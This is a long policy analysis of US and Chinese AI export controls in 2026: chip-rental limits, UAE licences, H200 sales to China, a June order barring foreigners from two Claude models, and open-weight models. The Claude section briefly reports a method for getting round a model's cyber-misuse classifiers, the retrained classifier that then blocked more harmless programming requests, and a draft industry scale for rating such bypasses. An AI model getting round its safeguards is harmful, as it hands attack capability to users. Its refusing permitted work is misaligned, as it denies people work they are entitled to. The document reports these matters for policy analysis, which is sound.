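But smaller models can be very good. DeepSeek reported that the final training of DeepSeek-V3, its main model of December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The same training would take about five months on 758 H100s. The figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the whole project would have taken longer. A company could also use the rented chips to adapt an existing model or to run one for its customers.

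If a Chinese company rented 700 chips from each of several data centres, it could not combine them into one large training run without crossing the limit. BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work as a single system, and digital links count. The company might still use unconnected sites for separate jobs, such as serving customers in different countries.

It is less clear whether each Chinese customer gets its own allowance. National Law Review describes a limit on access for "a company", but most of the law firms write "companies", which suggests that a data centre has to count all its Chinese customers' access together. On that reading, ten start-ups that each rented 100 H100s in the same building would together need a licence.

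A data centre above the limit can still apply for a licence. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained how it will decide on these applications. Under the rules as written, BIS will treat large rentals more leniently than purchases, since it still presumes denial when a Chinese-headquartered company wants to buy advanced chips for its own data centre abroad.

### Does BIS have the authority?

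The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The bureau's legal case for restricting chips that foreign data centres would rent to Chinese companies looks strongest for new shipments, because BIS already refuses some exports over how the buyer will use the goods.

Export controls are harder to apply to chips that are already in a Malaysian data centre. If the owner rents them to a new Chinese customer, BIS counts the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)". A court might reasonably find that no transfer has taken place, because the chips stay in the same rack and belong to the same company.

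BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act also weakens its case. The bill would expand BIS's powers to cover remote access to controlled chips, and BIS apparently supported it because it thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators backed a Senate version, but the bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief in favour of such a law, also argues that existing controls do not clearly cover rented computing.

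The opposing argument is that Congress often passes laws to clarify powers that an agency already has. A company that wants to test the point would have to sue the agency that decides its licences, so a court may not rule on it soon.

BIS has also claimed that some rentals were already illegal. Since 2023 its rules have required a licence for chips sent abroad "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It now reads this phrase to include a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing capacity, and advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. National Law Review's account mocks the idea that the ban had existed all along without anyone noticing, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable". In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement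 of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) had told genuine data-centre operators that, until further notice, the guidance did not require them to stop using their chips, so an operator could easily have concluded that it was obeying the law.

The United States may not need to win in court to enforce its export controls. A Malaysian operator with no American business could ignore BIS, but it might then never receive another Nvidia chip. China enforced its order against Manus in a similar way, through people and investors who had too much to lose by defying it.

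### How other governments responded

China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised measures to protect China's interests. The rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet President Xi.

Malaysia and Singapore had spoken about Megaspeed a few days before the rule appeared. Malaysia's investment ministry said the country welcomed data centres but would not let anyone use Malaysia to get around export controls. Its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, expressed similar concern that month about misuse of his country's position. These statements show that both governments are willing to police smuggling, which is easier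 for them to support than a limit on legal customers.

They also have strong reasons to cooperate. When BIS reviews a licence for one of the five countries, it will consider how well that country controls its own exports and how closely it works with American investigators. The US government has also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. This pressure may lead South-East Asian countries to adopt similar export rules. That would harmonise rules on who gets the chips, which have little to do with whether the models trained on them are safe.

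### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) obtained American chips by bargaining for them. Its main AI company, G42, used to buy equipment from Huawei and invest in Chinese technology companies, which worried American officials. In late 2023 its chief executive said it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The break with China mainly concerned hardware and investments, and some Emirati models are still built on Chinese open weights.

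During Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025, the two countries announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with up to five gigawatts of power. Its best-known part is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre that G42 agreed to build and that OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent anyone from diverting the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. That many chips would provide more than 150 times the computing power that a foreign data centre can now offer Chinese companies without a licence.

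Under the November 2026 rule, most shipments of advanced chips to the UAE need a licence, which BIS presumes it will approve. Shipments need no licence if the recipient and all the users are on a list of approved entities. Holland & Knight describes the licence requirement as new, whereas The Legal 500 says the rule preserves favourable treatment that the UAE received in July 2026. Approval does not cancel the worldwide limit, so an approved Emirati company would still need a separate licence to rent a large number of chips to a Chinese developer.

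Nearly all the conditions the governments have published concern security: where the chips are, who can use them and whether they might reach China. No published licence condition requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before training or releasing it in Abu Dhabi. The closest thing to a safety duty is an assurance agreement that Microsoft and G42 signed as part of Microsoft's investment. They drew it up in consultation with both governments, and it covers "responsible AI" as well as trade and security law. The public announcement describes these commitments only in general terms.

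The United States could attach safety conditions to chip licences, such as requiring large buyers to share test results with it or to let outside experts examine their models. A country that wants 35,000 chips would probably accept. But American law does not impose these requirements on developers at home, and the government would find it hard to explain why testing that is voluntary for OpenAI in California should be compulsory in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI will presumably run its own safety tests wherever it trains a model, but as company policy rather than as a condition of the chip deal.

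### Selling the H200 to China

While it was restricting rentals, the United States also made it easier for companies in China to buy one fairly advanced chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. Qualifying chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100, but faster memory. The newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not qualify. When Trump announced the policy in December 2025, he said that the United States would take 25% of the sales.

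An exporter has to certify that exporting the chips to China will not make American customers wait longer for theirs, and that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. The Chinese recipient must keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, and the exporter has to list remote users from China and several other countries. An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. None of these conditions involves testing the models that Chinese companies train on the chips.

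The more generous review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence to send H200s to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. The January policy can therefore make it easier for a Chinese company to get a chip in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur, where American investigators would have a better chance of inspecting it. Katten's summary suggests that this was still the case after the November rule.

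The Tech Portal describes the shipments to China as limited. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that the policy will help China develop advanced models, and that the United States will struggle to check how companies use the chips once they arrive.

### Do the controls slow China down?

Chinese companies have paid foreign data centres for access to American chips and, according to Reuters, hurried to secure more access before the November rule. They would have had little reason to do this if Chinese chips had been as good and as plentiful. The controls have therefore probably made AI development in China slower or more expensive, although the size of the effect is hard to measure because nobody knows what Chinese developers would have built without them.

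Earlier controls also had large gaps. *Where the Chips Fall*, CSIS's history of the controls from 2022 to 2024, says regulators underestimated how much a developer could do with many weaker chips. The regulations also relied too heavily on the speed of the connections between chips, which manufacturers could easily adjust or understate. The controls were supposed to hold China at 14- to 16-nanometre technology, but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a much more advanced 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese company SMIC.

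That phone showed that Chinese engineers could make more advanced chips than American officials had planned for, but not that SMIC could make large AI chips cheaply or in the numbers that a major developer needs. People often cite it as proof that export controls speed up substitution, but some of this progress would have happened anyway, because China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022.

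The case for substitution is stronger on the demand side. A Chinese developer that can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has less reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's chips or put up with their faults. If it loses that access, Huawei gains a customer whose money and feedback help it improve. Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would hurt the United States, according to Gizmodo reporting cited by The Tech Portal. Nvidia would lose sales under the rule, but that does not make its argument wrong.

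Supporters of controls can accept all of this and still think a delay is worth giving Huawei a larger market later, especially if they expect the decisive advances in AI within a few years. Separate restrictions on chip-making machines affect this trade-off because they limit how quickly Chinese factories can meet the new demand.

American policy in late 2026 is a compromise between keeping Chinese companies on American technology and limiting their computing power. Chinese companies may be able to buy H200s, which should keep some of them using Nvidia's software, but they need permission to rent large numbers of newer chips abroad. The compromise could work if the H200 is good enough to discourage substitution but too weak to let China catch up, though it is hard to find a chip that meets both conditions. BIS's decisions on rental licences will matter too, because a company that loses its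 capacity in Malaysia in February will have to decide what to use instead.

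## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. Commerce lifted the order 18 days later. The order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular AI model, and it came ten days after an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models.

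### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that could help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected companies and agencies use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own software.

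Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. It required an individual licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a possible way round Fable 5's safeguards.

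Researchers at Amazon had reported the method, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic tested whether eight other models, including older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the report's most serious result, and all eight could. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

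On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter mentioned "significant progress" and listed the approved organisations in an annex. All of them were American. On 30 June a third letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

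So for four days organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while Fable 5, the safer public version, stayed offline. This was probably because Commerce could list the few organisations that used Mythos 5, but nobody could list the users of Fable 5.

### Why Anthropic shut out Americans too

The order depended on who the user was as well as where they were, so it would not have been enough to estimate which country a request came from, as online services usually can. If a French engineer on a work visa shared an office in Boston with an American, the order barred her but not him, even if they used the same company account. Permanent residents were exempt too, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Anthropic would therefore have needed to check some users' immigration papers as well as their passports.

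Business customers make this harder. National Law Review points out that many requests reach a model through other companies' software, including automated agents. If a bank has built Fable 5 into its programming tools, Anthropic knows the bank is sending requests but may not know which programmer typed them. The bank would have to check its staff and contractors, and any supplier whose software calls the model would have to do the same.

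A provider in this position can either close the service or check every user, because it cannot tell who is foreign without seeing their documents. The checks would also sometimes be wrong. If 100 million foreigners tried to use a model and the check wrongly admitted one in a thousand, 100,000 would get in, and on the government's theory giving each of them access would be an unlicensed export.

The other option is to serve only a short list of approved customers, as Commerce allowed for Mythos 5. That suits a specialist product, but it would have closed Fable 5 to the general public.

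### Foreign staff

The order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in California just as it did to customers in Shanghai. Until 26 June these employees could not legally use either model without a licence, even if they had helped to build it. The second letter lifted this restriction for the foreign staff of Anthropic and the approved organisations (Reddie, 2026), but only for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter made no exemption for Fable 5, the safer model, so foreign engineers apparently still needed a licence to use it until 30 June.

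The number of people affected is unclear, and neither of Anthropic's statements gives a figure. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading laboratories "runs up to 70 percent", and conclude that such a ban locks out most of the laboratories' own engineers. They do not name the laboratories or explain how the share was calculated. Even if the figure is right, the conclusion does not follow, because many foreign-born engineers have become American citizens or permanent residents. For the same reason, the finding that about two-thirds of leading AI researchers in the United States took their first degree abroad does not show how many of them the order barred. The order mainly affected people on temporary visas and staff in foreign offices.

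A long ban would have been serious for the engineers it barred. An engineer who cannot use a model cannot easily test it, repair its safeguards or use its errors to build the next one. Companies might also hire fewer people abroad. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, worried that American companies would have less reason to recruit in London, where Anthropic has an office. Visa limits tend to push some jobs out of the United States, but a ban on foreigners using the product gives employers no reason to move those jobs, because a foreign engineer would be barred in London too.

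### Foreign safety testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had worked on both models before their release. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with such access, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic also named AISI among the testers of Fable 5's safeguards.

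AISI probably lost access on 12 June, though neither Anthropic nor the British government seems to have confirmed this. The order had no exception for allied governments, Anthropic removed access for all users, and the organisations readmitted on 26 June were American. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that the restrictions covered safety institutes outside the United States, but does not name AISI. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

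The order did less damage because it came after AISI's pre-release testing. But testing continues after release, and Anthropic changed the safeguards while the order was in force. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old and new versions. Anthropic's account does not mention any foreign institute doing the same. Fable 5 may therefore have returned to British users with a safeguard that only American officials had examined.

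The European Union had less access to lose but waited longer for it. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the order blocked this access within days. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not test.

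An export control can interrupt another country's safety testing, but foreign testers can also lose access without one. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, although it gave access to similar American organisations, according to a Financial Times report summarised in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get to test further models from either company. No export order was in force on either occasion. AISI's access seems to depend on the companies' goodwill and on how they expect the US government to react.

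### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a licence where the published rules don't require one. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

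The second ground is a weak justification for a worldwide ban, which would stop a dentist in Toronto from using Fable 5 because of a risk from Chinese or Russian intelligence. Officials could fairly reply that an intelligence agency can easily open an account on an anonymous public service under a false name in Canada. But this does not explain why the order also covered Anthropic's employees and allied governments, whose identities were known.

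A larger difficulty is whether using a hosted model involves an export at all. The deemed-export rule covers only a release of technology or source code, and someone who asks Fable 5 a question never sees the model's code or weights (the numbers it learned in training). Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release. BIS itself said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and its earlier advice on cloud services supported the same conclusion.

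Another problem, according to Mayer Brown, is that the regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some item, and Lutnick did not say which item Claude was required for.

Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on its responses. This can move some of the first model's ability abroad without anyone copying its weights. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Distillation also takes many questions, so it seems a better reason to limit heavy or suspicious use than to stop a person from asking even one.

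The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. This avoids the problem of release, since the user receives the answer. But it would justify requiring a licence only for those answers, and the order covered the models as a whole.

Harvard Law Review accepts that giving a foreign national access to the weights is probably a release of technology. The order may therefore have been most defensible legally where it affected the employees who built the model and work directly on its weights.

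A court may never settle this. SC Magazine UK reports that Legion, a legal technology start-up whose developers in Canada had lost access, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later, which left Legion with much less to ask a judge for.

In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process legally required before it identifies an emerging technology. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the is-informed letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He was describing how such letters work in general. That may be enough for the military-intelligence ground, but it does not obviously answer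 the question about emerging technology.

### Was the order justified?

The government had reason to worry about the model. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Since Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, a method that completely defeated them could have given anyone with an account Mythos 5's abilities.

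According to Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in saying so, the reported method did much less than this. Kessler told the committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such work. The government has not published an evaluation that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's own tester, agreed that both the old safeguards, whose supposed weakness led to the order, and the new ones were extraordinarily strong.

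A better defence of the order is that it was fast. A letter to one company takes effect at once, whereas a new regulation can take months, and officials may not have known on 12 June how far the method went. This would justify stopping access for a few days while experts tested the model. It is harder to justify stopping it for 18 days, during which security teams that used the models to repair their own systems also lost access.

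The government also obtained conditions from Anthropic, which promised to give it expanded early access to models that advance national-security capabilities, report serious safeguard failures quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It is hard to know how much of this was new, because the company had worked with federal testers for nearly two years and says its list combines existing work with new proposals.

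Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path in the June executive order. A developer can still decline to show its model to the government before release, but it now risks a licence requirement afterwards. The United States became less permissive in practice, although it still had no binding federal test for new models.

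Critics objected most to the lack of published criteria. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts American practice with the EU's AI Act, which specifies when officials may demand information about a model or evaluate it. The US government could fairly withhold the method itself, because attackers might copy it, but still say how serious a failure must be before it intervenes, without describing any particular one.

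Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun to draft a scale that might help. It would score each way round a model's safeguards on four questions:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon method would have scored low on the first question, because weaker models gave the same results. Governments could use such a scale to agree on when to act, which would make it one of the few steps towards a common safety standard to come out of the episode. But the scale is a draft by companies, the named ones are all American, and no government has to follow it.

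Critics also argue that the order taught foreign customers to distrust American suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that foreign developers advertised models free of American control within days. Those developers must have built their models before 12 June, so the order can have changed little except their advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser give no figures for customers who left. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it.

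The argument is more convincing for contracts not yet signed. A British hospital choosing an AI system for the next five years now knows that its supplier can lose permission to serve it in an afternoon. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted by SC Magazine UK, notes that chip controls are generally announced in advance, which gives businesses time to plan around them. Anthropic reportedly had only 90 minutes to respond. A sensible customer will at least want a second supplier, and may want one outside the United States.

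Some commentators suspected that a grudge lay behind the order. Earlier in 2026 the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over how the military could use its models, and the two sides were still in court. The dispute may have made officials quicker to act, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the government also asked a rival company to hold back its new models in June.

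### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day Commerce readmitted some users of Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models, called Sol, Terra and Luna. It first released them only to what it called a "small group of trusted partners", whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown quotes the company as saying it did this at the government's request, after showing officials what the models could do. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and expected wider release within weeks.

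Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic, but the two cases differ legally. OpenAI said it had received a request, and no export order against it has become public, so it could in principle have refused. But the government had forced a competitor to withdraw its newest product two weeks earlier, which must have put some pressure on OpenAI to comply.

The result was much the same for foreign customers, since most of them could not use the new models. The request did less harm to OpenAI's business, because delaying a launch did not mean switching off a service people already used. It was also easier to follow, because OpenAI only needed to know which partners it had approved and did not have to check anyone's nationality.

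A request is harder to challenge than an order, though. Legion could sue over the Anthropic letter because the government had imposed a legal duty. A foreign company waiting for GPT-5.6 would have had no comparable order to challenge in court, and no published criteria for when it would get access.

### After the repeal of the control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had put some model weights on the control list under the number 4E091, the only listed control written specifically for AI models. According to JD Supra, it required a licence worldwide for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about five times the outside estimate for GPT-4. Open-weight models were exempt, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that closed models less powerful than the best open ones were too.

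BIS never enforced the rule, but Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking whether it covered their weights. Since the repeal in November 2026, a developer copying a closed model to its own data centre in Warsaw no longer has to check whether 4E091 applies. The model's weights are still unpublished technology, so BIS can require a licence based on who will receive them or how they will be used.

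The repeal would have made no difference in June, because the listed control covered copies of the weights, which Fable 5's users never received, and Lutnick did not rely on it. Both of the legal grounds he used remain available, so Commerce could still send a similar letter. The November rule adds a similar power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS can now inform a company individually that its chips present an unacceptable risk of restricted use in a data centre.

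However, that rule does not settle the argument about hosted models, because it concerns chips physically sent abroad. Claude's weights stay on the company's servers when a foreigner uses the model, so the government would still have to show that answering a question amounts to exporting the model.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use 0Y521, a holding category for technologies it wants to control before it has written a permanent entry for them. BIS could publish there the technical features that make a model too risky to export freely. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence, and foreign testers could ask for an exception in advance. But a published control would apply to every company whose model met the description, and an administration that promised to remove barriers for AI developers may prefer to send letters to individual companies.

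## Open-weight models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people in other countries can copy the model, change it and publish the result without signing a contract. A university in Abu Dhabi did this with a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Singapore's national model also builds on Alibaba's work. American export law mostly does not restrict published weights. In October 2026 China proposed licences for exporting its most advanced models, with a fast route for open releases. Publishing weights also makes safety rules harder to enforce, because nobody can take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

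### From Alibaba's Qwen to K2-Think

Alibaba published its Qwen2.5 models in September 2024. One of them has 32 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on about 18 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, so the training took about

6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

Training Alibaba's model would take more than four months on the most chips that a foreign data centre can now provide to a Chinese company without an American licence. Alibaba released the model for free, under a licence that lets anyone modify and sell it if they keep the legal notices.

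A year later, researchers at MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, turned this model into a mathematical reasoning system, described in *K2-Think* (2025). They first trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, using a Chinese team's public dataset of long worked solutions. They then rewarded it for correct answers to problems that a computer can check. The finished system also plans its approach and compares several attempts. MBZUAI published the new weights on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models.

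The paper reports that K2-Think matched or beat much larger models at mathematics. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon disputed this, partly because some of the test problems had appeared in the training data. By then, people in at least four countries, each with different rules, had worked on the model or tested it.

| Step | Who | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Train and publish the base model | Alibaba, China | Chinese data and content law; the export catalogue did not yet list large language models |
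| Train it further | MBZUAI, United Arab Emirates | Alibaba's licence; American conditions on any American chips; no general Emirati AI statute |
| Host the files | Hugging Face, United States | American law, which excludes most published software from export controls |
| Download and change K2-Think | Anyone | The law of the country where that person works |

China requires a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI service to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models that had completed the filing by the end of 2025. The requirement covers services in China, so it did not apply to MBZUAI's website.

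Most modified models come from individuals and small groups. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,981 American and Chinese open models on a public leaderboard, of which 189 were official releases and 1,792 were modified versions. The best modified versions repeatedly equalled or beat the official ones, especially among small models. Selection explains some of this, because the best of many versions will score well partly by luck. One small Qwen model had 207 modified versions on the leaderboard.

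### Who uses Chinese open models

OpenRouter lets developers send requests to many companies' models from one account. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. The second figure seems to leave out less popular models, so the two may not be strictly comparable.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in that they are developers who like to switch between models, often to save money. The figures leave out people who use ChatGPT, companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines. They also count tokens, so one program that runs all night on a cheap model can outweigh a thousand people who each ask a question. The 61% shows that Chinese models are very popular with this group, not that they handle most of the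 world's AI use.

Other measures give different results. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese scientists mention Chinese open models in their papers at roughly similar rates, but that these models hardly appear in American patents. The team suspects that companies prefer not to name Chinese technology in legal documents. Publication delays may account for part of the difference. Patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months, so those mentioning a model from early 2025 would only have begun to appear in the second half of 2026.

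### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The size of the gap between open and closed models depends on the measure. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Stanford University's AI Index, which Jin and colleagues cite, found that the difference on some benchmarks had shrunk from 8% to 1.7% by early 2025. Both figures predate the strongest open and closed models of 2026. The lag is probably still months rather than years, but it could easily be more than three months.

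Chinese developers are much further behind in training compute. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch estimates that put the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about the same as outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. So Chinese companies get results close to the frontier with about as much computing as the leading American company used three and a half years earlier. They have become more efficient and have learned from others' published work and, according to American companies, from American models' answers.

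Public comparisons can also understate the gap, because they cover only released models and American companies have not released some of their strongest ones.

### Did American restrictions push China towards openness?

Jin and colleagues tested whether American restrictions coincided with more open development in China. They chose four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip-making, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They counted how often people "forked" projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in the five weeks before and the five weeks after each event. Forking a project means copying it into one's own account, usually to use or change it.

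They then compared Chinese with American forks, and projects related to language models with other projects:

effect = (Chinese rise − American rise) for language-model projects − (Chinese rise − American rise) for other projects.

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that made Chinese programmers busier in general, such as the end of a holiday. For language-model projects, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 in the Chinese series, or about one extra fork every seven weeks, and by 0.012 in the American one. The gap was widest around the time of the chip controls, as one would expect if developers were looking for models they could run without the newest chips.

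The study's main weakness is that it infers users' countries from the time of day, because GitHub's public records do not reliably give them. It counts forks recorded up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American, which gives China 18 of the 24 hours. If the hours are in universal time, as in GitHub's public archive, the Chinese series also includes the European working day and the morning in New York. A worldwide rise spread evenly over the day would put 75% of the extra forks in the Chinese series. The actual share was about 92% (0.143 out of 0.155), so the long window could explain much of the difference between the Chinese and American series, but probably not all of it. Indian and German programmers might explain some of the rest.

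Other events fell inside the five-week windows. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out 13 days after the CHIPS Act, and DeepSeek published its V3 model 24 days after the December 2024 controls. Either release could have set off a wave of copying even without the US measures.

Jin and colleagues claim only an association, with good reason. Their own history of Chinese policy shows that China's five-year plan was already promoting open-source communities in 2021, before any of the four events. Chinese companies also had a commercial reason to publish their weights. ChinaTalk argues that they were catching up with better-known rivals, and that giving models away lost them revenue but gained them trust and users.

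Chip controls may still have strengthened that reason. A company without enough chips to serve customers abroad can publish its weights and let customers run the model on their own chips. The study also found that Chinese research shifted after 2022 towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models. This shift is consistent with an effect of the controls, though companies everywhere want cheaper models.

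### GLM-5.2 and the order on Claude

Graylin and Rosenwasser treat three foreign releases in June 2026 as responses to the American order that barred foreign nationals from two Claude models. The best known is GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. The order came on 12 June, and Z.ai began rolling out its model the next day, according to *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* in Tom's Hardware.

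Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* notes that the model went only to subscribers of Z.ai's coding service on Saturday, the first day of its release. Park (2026), in *Zhipu Doubles Down on Open Access as Beijing Considers Closing the Door*, dates the release under an open licence to 16 June. If that date is right, foreigners who wanted a model that no government could switch off had to wait three more days.

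Z.ai must have trained its 744-billion-parameter model before the order, so the order can at most have sped up the launch. Interconnects suggests that the company did rush, since a Saturday launch is odd, but links the timing to a different complaint about Anthropic, whose safeguards had quietly restricted some AI researchers. Z.ai may have wanted to take advantage of both grievances, or it may simply have been ready to launch.

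Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Qwen, a day after Z.ai's launch. Modifying an existing model is much faster than training a new one, but officials are unlikely to have started and finished in two days. The best evidence of a deliberate response is that the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of "the risk of export controls".

Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips, though nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed this. If true, it would matter more for American policy than the model's launch date.

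### Why export controls rarely reach published weights

If the American exclusion for published software covers open weights, a developer may need a licence to send unpublished weights to one company in Shanghai but probably does not need one to post the same file for the whole world. The exclusion makes more sense after publication than before it, since a licence requirement cannot keep a file from people who already have it.

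Reuters reported in July 2026 that China's Commerce Ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The talks covered open-weight models as well as closed ones, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*.

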